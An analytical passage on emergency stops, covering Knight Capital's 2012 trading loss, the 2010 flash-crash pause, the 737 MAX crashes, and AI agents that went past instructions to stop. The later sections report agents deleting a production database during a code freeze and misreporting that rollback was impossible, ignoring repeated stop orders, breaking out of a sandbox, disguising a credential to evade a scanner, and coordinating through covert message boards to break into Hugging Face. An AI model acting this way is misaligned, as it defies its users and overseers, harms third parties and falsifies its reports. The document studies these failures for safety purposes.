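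Knight's staff could have discovered the mistake in several ways. If they had counted the child orders leaving each server, they would have found that the excess came from the one server without the new code. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A list of the software on each server would also have shown that this server lacked the new code. The morning's emails mentioned a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, but nobody used them in the diagnosis. Staff could also have tested the repair by removing the new code from a single server. The router was working so fast that they would probably have seen the result within seconds.

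The repair's share of the loss is hard to determine. The SEC found that the repair "worsened the problem" but did not say when it took place or how many customer orders arrived afterward. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared that morning's trading in all NYSE stocks with the previous week's average. Volume was 12 per cent higher in the first minute and 116 per cent higher by the third, and it peaked at 9:58 at six times the usual level. The fault's spread from one server to eight might explain part of the rise, but so might other traders' reactions to the strange prices. The eighth server would have kept losing money whatever staff did to the other seven.

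### Why nobody disconnected the router

Knight could have cut the router off from the market and looked for the fault afterwards. This would have worked without a correct diagnosis, whether the new code or the old code was to blame. Traders at other firms were astonished that Knight took so long to stop the trading. David Lauer, who had worked in high-speed trading, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two would have surprised him.

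The SEC attributed the failure mainly to a lack of preparation. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no guidance for its technical staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. It relied on them to find and fix the problem while the system was live. There was no automatic stop either. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At the average rate at which Knight built up its final holdings, it would have passed the limit in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

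An earlier accident had given Knight a reason to look for such gaps. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate prices on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible and added an item to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders without anything to stop them.

Knight had some reason to hesitate because it was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that other people can trade. Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) noted that most high-speed traders can switch off as soon as they sense trouble, but market makers have to stay open unless there is a major error. Joyce later objected to the kill switches that regulators and exchanges were discussing, because they might halt all of a firm's trading when only one part was at fault.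 IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading* replied that such a switch might have saved Knight a lot of money. The reply is persuasive in this case because Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of faulty trading, and an error of that size would surely have justified going offline.

Accounts differ on who stopped the orders. The SEC wrote only that Knight stopped sending them. According to a press report based on unnamed sources and quoted on the technology site Slashdot, the NYSE called Knight several times and then decided to shut the firm off.

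Stopping the router did not undo its trades. The NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*. Knight had to get rid of the rest of its holdings, and Goldman Sachs bought shares from it at a discount. Two days after the accident, Knight had emergency funding and some brokers were again sending it orders. It survived because of a $400 million rescue that gave outside investors most of the company. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review, among other things, its incident response procedures.

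### The five-second pause of 2010

Two years before Knight's accident, an automatic stop had worked much faster in another market. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length from the official report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets.

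At 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when trading was heavier. In 13 minutes the E-mini fell by 5.1 per cent, and waiting buy orders fell to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

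At 2:45:28 a rule of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The rule is meant to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explained that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose by 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

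The official report describes the pause as a measure to prevent further declines and notes that prices stabilised after it. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, went further and claimed that the pause let traders supply the missing orders and ultimately led to the recovery. CME had an interest in praising its own rule, but the regulators' joint advisory committee also concluded that the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, though it warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. Kirilenko and colleagues, some of whom had worked for the futures regulator, recommended short pauses followed by an auction to reopen trading in an orderly way.

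WatersTechnology's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers After Black Monday* argued that aggressive automatic triggers for halts can make matters worse when a quick reaction would have solved the problem, and can leave a market maker exposed while it is shut out. The timing of the 2010 pause, at the E-mini's lowest point of the day, suggests but does not prove that it caused the recovery, since low prices might have drawn buyers back anyway. The pause also covered only one product. Some individual shares went on falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level.

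The exchange's rule could pause trading without anyone knowing who was selling or why, whereas Knight's staff looked for a cause while the losses grew. But a five-second pause would not have saved Knight. The E-mini recovered because traders could bring in new orders during and after the pause. Knight's router would have resumed where it left off, so Knight needed a stop that lasted until someone had found the fault.

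### How far the case applies to AI

An AI agent can also do a great deal of damage while people are still working out what is wrong, and its operator may be just as tempted to undo the latest change. Suppose a company updates its payment agent to check each supplier's bank details, and also raises the agent's payment limit. The next day some payments go wrong, and staff restore the old version. If they leave the higher limit in place, the old version can make larger payments than before without checking bank details. Before restoring an earlier version, an operator has to check whether its permissions and inputs have changed since it last worked.

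AI failures are likely to be harder to diagnose. Once Knight's programmers looked in the right place, they could read the code and see why it kept sending orders. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so an operator may have to stop an agent without knowing the cause, which makes a rehearsed way of disconnecting it more valuable. Proposals for circuit breakers in AI policy are based on preset limits, which are easiest to apply to things a computer can count, such as payments per minute. They would be less help against an agent that does harm with a single well-chosen email.

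The Knight accident is good evidence that operators can make a fault worse through a mistaken repair, but it provides no evidence about systems that resist being stopped. Knight's router had no goals, and it could not detect the staff's attempts to stop it or adapt to them. If they had disconnected it, it would not have looked for another connection to the market.

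## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes: crews against an automatic system

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft had an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which used no AI. Unlike Knight's router, MCAS responded to its operators, because it could act again five seconds after each correction by the pilots.

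### One sensor and a five-second wait

An airliner has a small horizontal wing at its tail, the stabiliser. Pilots tilt it to "trim" the aircraft, so that the nose stays where they want it without constant pressure on the control column. If the stabiliser pushes the nose too far down, they have to pull back hard on the column to fly level. On the 737 they trim with electric switches on the control wheel, or by turning a separate trim wheel by hand.

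The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added an automatic system, MCAS, to counter this. The US National Transportation Safety Board described how it worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS could act only in manual flight with the flaps (wing panels extended for take-off and landing) fully retracted. If the measured angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was above a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with their electric switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

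The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one, according to Indonesian investigators cited in Samoa Observer's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. If that sensor kept giving a high reading, MCAS could act repeatedly. A brief tap on the trim switches then did more harm than good, because it undid little of the previous movement and allowed another nose-down movement of up to ten seconds.

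The pilots could stop MCAS and keep it off by using two cutout switches, which cut off electric commands to the stabiliser's motor. But the switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to move the stabiliser with the hand wheel.

### Lion Air 610: more than twenty corrections

In late October 2018, pilots of the Lion Air aircraft repeatedly reported faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the engineer had not recorded the installation test readings. KNKT also found that photographs the engineer had described as showing the test were of a different aircraft.

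On the next flight, that evening, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS acted several times. The captain noticed the automatic trimming and used the cutout switches. When he turned the electric trim back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. In the log, they reported the disagreeing speed and altitude displays and a warning light, but not the trim problem. Engineers in Jakarta worked on the reported faults and released the aircraft at 2:30 in the morning.

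A different crew took off at 6:20. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker began to vibrate his control column, warning that the wings might be about to lose lift, and it continued for most of the flight. Within about half a minute of lift-off, the first officer reported that the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. At 6:21:37 the captain asked him to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but he did not respond.

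The flaps finished retracting at 6:22:33, and automatic trim pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain had the flaps extended again, which disabled MCAS. He could hardly have known this, because neither the flight manual nor the crew's training included any information about MCAS. At 6:25:13 the flaps began to retract again, and MCAS resumed 14 seconds later. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of this second retraction.

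KNKT's timeline lists 21 MCAS activations over the next five minutes or so. At 6:26:00, for example, MCAS began moving the stabiliser, and several seconds later the captain interrupted it by trimming up for six seconds. His corrections kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the unreliable airspeed checklist, which he had taken almost a minute to find, and answering air traffic controllers, who kept giving the crew new headings. The captain called an engineer, who was travelling as a passenger, into the cockpit and asked someone to "look what happened".

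At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT does not report that the captain explained the trimming that had kept the aircraft level. The first officer made shorter corrections than the captain had. When the automatic trim pushed the nose down for eight seconds at 6:31:00, he trimmed up for one second. Over the last 54 seconds of the recording, the automatic trim ran nose down for about 24 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed up for about ten.

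The first officer was soon pulling the column with 82 pounds of force. He told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was also talking to a controller, replied that it was OK. By 6:31:46 they were descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. The electric trim worked until the end, which means neither pilot had set the switches to cutout.

### Ethiopian 302: a stop that left the damage in place

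Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive. It warned of repeated nose-down trim and instructed pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines added the instructions to its flight manual. Regulators did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

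The table follows the recorded history in *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB). Lower trim numbers mean more nose-down trim, and the take-off setting was 5.6.

| Local time | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 8:38:44 | Left sensor begins to fail and soon reads 74.5°, against about 15° on the right; stick shaker starts; speed and altitude displays diverge | Captain lowers the nose from 15° to about 7–8° |
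| 8:39:23 | Autopilot engages for 32 seconds | Captain's third attempt to engage it |
| 8:40:00 | MCAS acts for 9 seconds; trim falls to 2.1 | Captain pulls with about 90 pounds of force, then trims up for 2 seconds |
| 8:40:22 | MCAS acts again | Captain trims up for 9 seconds |
| 8:40:38 | Trim is at 2.3 | First officer suggests cutout; captain agrees |
| 8:40:43 | MCAS commands a third movement; stabiliser stays still | Both pilots pull on their columns |
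| 8:41:21 | Overspeed warning starts | Both pilots remark on the speed |
| 8:41:56 | Trim hardly changes | First officer tries to trim by hand and says it is not working |
| 8:43:11 | Electric trim is working again | Crew try the autopilot and trim up twice, briefly |
| 8:43:21 | MCAS acts for 5 seconds; trim falls from 2.3 to 1 | Crew pull, but the nose drops |
| 8:43:44 | Recording ends, with the nose more than 40° down | |

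The crew cut off the electric trim 38 seconds after MCAS first acted, which stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser. But the stabiliser was still far out of position, and both pilots then had to pull on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds. With the electric trim off, the stabiliser had to be moved with a hand wheel connected to it by cables. The wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft goes faster, because the air presses harder on the tail, and pulling on the column can add to the load. The aircraft was flying at 340 knots or more, above its maximum operating speed, partly because the engines had stayed near take-off power.

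A little over a minute after the first officer failed to trim by hand, the captain said that pulling on the columns was not enough, then added, "Put them up." The cockpit recorder picked up a click that sounded like the cutout switches returning to normal. The crew probably wanted electric power to raise the nose, since they immediately tried the autopilot and the electric trim. But they trimmed up only briefly, and five seconds later MCAS activated for the fourth time.

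Leaving the switches at cutout, as the directive required, would have prevented this last movement, but the pilots would still have been pulling hard on their columns, with a trim wheel they could not turn. They might have been able to turn it by reducing engine power and slowing down. They could also have trimmed the nose further up electrically before using the cutout switches.

### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

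To get the MAX certified, Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the column. If the movements continued, the pilots would follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included the cutout switches. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, under which such forces would not last for "any significant duration". The passage the NTSB quotes gives no limit in seconds.

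Partly because of these assumptions, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". This classification determined the safety requirements that MCAS and its supporting systems had to meet. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots felt the column forces increase and could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the failed sensor, so the test included no stick shaker and no alerts about disagreeing speeds and altitudes.

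On the real flights, the bad sensor caused all of these alerts at once. Each could suggest a different problem, and the cockpit displays did not show the pilots which to deal with first. The NTSB cites research in which several competing alerts overloaded people's attention, causing them to respond late or to the wrong thing. It compares the two accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew quickly identify blocked speed probes.

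The NTSB recommended that manufacturers assess the effect of all the alerts a fault could produce, and that the FAA develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots. It also called for cockpit systems that show crews which action is most urgent.

### The pilot as an emergency stop

Boeing's assessment treated the pilots as a separate safeguard, but the broken sensor that set off MCAS also made it harder for them to respond. As an invented example, suppose that a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000 and that pilots fail to deal with it one time in 100. The chance of disaster is then one in a million per flight. If the alarms that come with the fault raise the pilots' failure rate to one in four, the chance becomes one in 40,000, which is 25 times higher. A test of a human safeguard therefore has to reproduce the whole emergency. An engineer who can stop a misbehaving AI agent in a quiet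 drill may take much longer if the fault behind the misbehavior is also filling the screen with other errors.

The cutout switches also took away the pilots' best means of undoing what MCAS had done. An operator of an AI agent could create the same problem by cancelling a login that staff also need to reverse the agent's payments. Designers of an emergency stop should therefore check what people will need to do after using it and whether they still can.

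Boeing's redesign made safety depend less on pilots reacting quickly. Boeing said in 2019 that MCAS would now act only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots would always be able to overpower it by pulling on the column.

### Disagreement over the causes

KNKT concluded that several factors together caused the Lion Air crash. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reported that there were nine, beginning with Boeing, and that the accident would not have happened without the others. Euronews (2019) summarised them as flaws in the aircraft's design, inadequate training and maintenance problems. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* cited an advance copy of the report, which said that the airline should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults and that 31 pages were missing from its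 October maintenance logs.

The pilots' training records also contained some warnings. An instructor wrote in 2013 that the first officer tended to fixate on one thing and lose awareness of others. Five months before the crash, an assessor told the captain to use standard signals when communicating in an emergency. Such remarks are easy to overrate after an accident, and the captain had passed all his checks.

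Investigators disagreed more sharply over the Ethiopian crash. EAIB blamed Boeing alone and called the final dive "unrecoverable", according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB objected, in comments quoted by Aviation Week, that "appropriate crew management of the event" would have let the pilots recover even with MCAS pushing the nose down. The French investigators' summary, BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, lists inappropriate crew actions and damage to the sensor as well as MCAS. EAIB pointed to electrical and flight-control faults in the months before the crash and argued that a bird strike could not explain them.

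The NTSB's 2019 criticism of Boeing's assumptions about pilots does not contradict its later criticism of the Ethiopian crew. The agency's chairman stressed at the time that the 2019 report did not analyse what the accident pilots did, as AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reported. Boeing may have been wrong to rely on crews to save the aircraft even if a crew could have done so. Three crews are known to have faced this fault. The Lion Air pilots flying the night before the first crash landed safely, which showed that recovery was possible even without knowing about MCAS, but the other two crews crashed.

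### A fixed rule that looked like an opponent

MCAS moved the stabiliser according to the sensor reading, the flaps, the autopilot and the time since the pilots had last trimmed. It had no goal for the pilots to frustrate, and it did not learn from their corrections. To the pilots, the flights may still have felt like a contest. The Lion Air captain raised the nose more than twenty times, and each time MCAS pushed it down again. The plane began to pitch down further after he handed control to the first officer, who was less practised at countering MCAS. When the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, MCAS sent its next command on schedule, but the stabiliser did not move and MCAS did not try another way to lower the nose.

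## Deployed agents that went past an instruction to stop

The pilots of the 737 MAX could oppose MCAS only with switches and physical force. Someone using an AI agent can also type an instruction in plain English, but the agent may not follow it. Agents doing real work did not follow such instructions in three incidents, which took place at the software company Replit, in a Meta researcher's email account and inside OpenAI.

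### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent by "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting the agent write it. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (The Register, 2025) reports that he had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live software, and had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) reported that the agent also had a standing instruction to show him every proposed change first.

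The agent deleted the production database anyway, the live copy that the business used. It held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of his experiment. It was too late to stop the deletion, so he could only question the agent and try to repair the damage.

The agent replied that it had run unauthorised commands and had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. That explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake will write something plausible whether or not it is accurate.

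The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version. He seems to have believed this at first, but then recovered the data himself. According to Replit's documentation, which the technology site The Stack quoted, a rollback reversed database changes along with everything else since the chosen checkpoint. Lemkin was relying on the malfunctioning system to tell him how to repair the damage it had done. If he had kept believing it, he might have started rebuilding records that he could have restored. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

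Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company introduced automatic separation between development and production databases, and began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. These fixes suggest that Lemkin's freeze had been only an instruction, and that nothing in the software kept the agent away from the production database if it didn't comply.

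### OpenClaw: three orders in three minutes

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and control through chat apps. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, ran it on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer. The agent had sorted a test inbox successfully for weeks. In February 2026 she gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

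The agent began moving old emails to the trash in bulk. In the screenshot Yue posted, which the software developer Willison (2026) described, she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She then sent three orders, a minute apart: "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended all the processes there.

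By then the agent had removed hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. It is unclear how many Yue lost for good, since email services usually keep trashed messages for a while. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which relies on Yue's account, says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails.

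Yue blamed an ordinary limit on the agent's working memory. A model can use only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window. The window holds the conversation and everything the agent has read, including her emails. When it fills up, the agent's software compacts it by replacing older text with a shorter version. Yue said that her real inbox, unlike the test inbox, was big enough to trigger compaction, and that her original instruction was lost in the process. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explained that an instruction in the agent's separate memory file would have survived.

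This explanation is uncertain. Before the incident, Yue had deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she later said she might have missed something. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent also told her it remembered her rule and had violated it. But her question had just reminded it of the rule, so its answer does not show that the rule was in its context window while it was deleting emails.

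Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting emails without approval, but it does not explain well why the agent continued after three new orders to stop. The way OpenClaw handled those orders is the likelier explanation.

### Instructed and enforced stops

An instructed stop is a message telling the model to stop, and it works only if the model processes the message and complies. An enforced stop uses ordinary software or hardware to end the agent's activity whatever the model does. An OpenClaw user can trigger either kind from the same chat window.

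In OpenClaw's documentation, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* explains that, by default, a message sent during a task reaches the model the next time the program calls it. The model handles the message along with everything else in its context window. But if the whole message matches a phrase on a fixed list, the program itself aborts the task.

OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the list previously contained only the command "/stop" and six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. Each had to be the entire message. A plain "stop" would have worked, but none of Yue's three orders was on the list. Because she added words to make her orders clearer, the program probably passed them to the model as requests instead of treating them as commands to stop.

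The next release accepted all three of her orders, including "do not do that", as stop commands, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The Openclaw Newsletter announced the release about two days after Yue's post. The close match with her wording suggests that the developers were responding to her, but the notes do not mention her, and it is not known which version she was using.

A longer list helps, but a message still has to match an entry exactly. "Stop deleting my emails" is not on the English list in the October 2026 documentation, so it would go to the model. Adding common words makes accidental stops more likely, and the current list no longer includes "wait". The documentation advises users to ask the agent to end any programs it has started in the background, so ending those programs again depends on the model.

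The same distinction applies to rules about what an agent may do. After the incident, Yue's agent wrote her approval rule into its memory file as a "hard rule". Compaction would not remove it from that file, but the model could still fail to follow it. Yue could enforce the rule by giving the agent permission to read her email but not to move or delete it.

Even an enforced stop doesn't help if the harm is done before anyone can trigger it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that in April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* covered a developer's claim, made in a since-deleted Reddit post, that an agent had destroyed 48,218 files in 103 seconds, along with the records needed to restore them.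 In both cases, narrower permissions and a backup the agent couldn't reach would have helped more than a stop button.

### OpenAI: blocks that failed and a pause that held

An OpenAI model found a way through a barrier that the company had enforced. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model, which was built to work alone for very long periods and which OpenAI was using internally under monitoring. In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told its model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

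The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub submission when the sandbox blocked them. The new model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a credential, so the model disguised the credential. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

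Both blocks were partial stops, and the model looked for a way around each one. According to OpenAI, the model was simply trying to complete its task.

OpenAI then paused all internal use of the model, and its post mentions no resistance to the pause. Before restoring access, the company turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models were "worse at remembering instructions" during long runs, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of the model's actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The monitor resembles a circuit breaker, except that it relies on a judgement about the model's behaviour instead of a preset limit.

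OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine. It had no effect only because it timed out, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

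OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is the company's own assessment and covers only one model's internal use. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face the same month.

Pausing the model could not undo what it had already published. OpenAI quickly closed the contest entry, but other participants had seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the contest. The leak did little harm because it revealed only a better way to train a small model. If the model had published customers' data in the same way, closing the entry would have come too late to protect them.

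### Why the stronger measures worked

Yue could stop her agent because it was running on one computer that she owned and could reach. She needed nobody's permission, and she did not have to understand the fault before ending the processes. OpenAI had similar advantages on a larger scale. It controlled all access to the model, and no outside customers depended on the model, so the pause mainly left its own staff without a research tool. Lemkin had nothing left to stop, but he could still restore his data.

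Yue could easily have lacked these advantages. If she had been on a train, she would have had to cut off the agent's access in her email provider's settings, if she knew how. An agent shared with a team, or one with copies on several rented servers, would have been even harder to stop.

None of the stronger measures led the agents to do more damage. Yue's agent carried on with the task it had started and showed no sign of trying to hide or to protect its processes. Her first attempts mainly lost her time, because the agent kept removing emails while she typed. But none of the three incidents tested how an agent would behave if it learned of a planned shutdown and had time to prepare, as models do in some laboratory shutdown tests.

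### What single incidents can establish

Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March and that speakers discussed it at a major technology conference in Barcelona. One of them, the researcher Kate Crawford, called for end-to-end audits of what an agent did and who was responsible. Such audits would be better evidence than the agents' own confessions.

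Advocates also use these cases to support larger claims. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* presents the Replit deletion as one of several early, small-scale glimpses of uncontrollable AI. The deletion shows that an agent can ignore a clear instruction while doing real work. But nobody tried to stop the agent while it was acting, so the case provides no evidence that it would have resisted being stopped. Lemkin also got his data back, though the AI-written entry in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) wrongly lists permanent data loss.

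The incidents also cannot show how often agents ignore instructions to stop. To work that out, researchers would need to know how many times people told agents to stop and how often the agents obeyed. People rarely post about an agent that stopped when asked, so a story like Yue's could appear whether agents ignore one order in ten or one in a million. OpenAI monitors its own staff's sessions and could estimate a rate for them, but its post gives no counts.

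## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026: a stop that came in stages

In July 2026, AI agents in internal OpenAI evaluations got out of an isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately turned off some of the agents' usual safeguards. Staff had noticed agents breaking the rules as early as May. They let a suspicious run continue in June, repaired a service that agents had taken over in early July, and then restarted the tests. Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers four days after the restart.

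Information about what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Three researchers from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, carried out a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

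### A hacking test with a shared service

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. In each task, an agent must attack a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI also had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations.

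Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but it could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a service OpenAI hosted on its internal network. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could therefore all reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public with more safeguards. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Although this result comes from OpenAI itself, it is a reason not to assume that customers would typically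 see the behaviour the agents showed in July.

### Warnings, a repair and a restart

Agents had begun misusing Artifactory during training. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

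| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no decision to stop | Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Heavy agent activity crashed Artifactory late on 4 July |
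| 5–6 July | Agents had taken over Artifactory as administrators | Take it offline, cancel the agents' credentials, rebuild it and block known weaknesses | The rebuild erased the old message board |
| 7 July | The known weaknesses had fixes, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board | Restart the cyber evaluations | Agents reached the internet and set up new message boards on 8 July |
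| 11–13 July | OpenAI had not noticed the attack | None | Agents compromised Hugging Face, which locked them out on 13 July |
| 19 July | An alert revealed unusual use of accounts linked to Artifactory | Stop the active ExploitGym runs | OpenAI investigated what the agents had done |
| 20 July | Credentials that the agents had stolen matched those in Hugging Face's own investigation | Block ExploitGym entirely and cut network access | OpenAI informed Hugging Face, then the public on 21 July |

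The staff who investigated on 27 June traced the alert to the correct evaluation and recognised that its agents were communicating through Artifactory, but they let the run continue. OpenAI does not say why. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so suspicious activity may have looked like a normal part of the test. The staff also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access the day before. OpenAI says its responders discovered this only on 5 July.

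Stopping that run would have ended the agents' administrator access sooner and might have prevented the crash. That alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attacking agents came from runs that OpenAI launched on or after 7 July. OpenAI would also have had to keep the evaluations off until it understood how and why agents were communicating.

The crash on 4 July forced OpenAI to act. Responders took Artifactory offline, saved its storage for investigation and cancelled the agents' credentials. They removed a shared login from new runs, restricted the requests agents could make, and reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker. A rebuilt version came online early on 6 July.

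This partial stop closed the routes that the responders knew about, but the same model would still face the same tasks and share a service with thousands of other agents. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board, even though one team had seen it in May and on-call staff had identified it in June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, and that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident.

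OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at around 21:00 UTC on 7 July. About three hours later, an agent reached an outside website. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were exchanging messages again, this time in folder names.

### Twelve hundred agents and an imaginary check

Late on 8 July, one agent set up what became the main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board.

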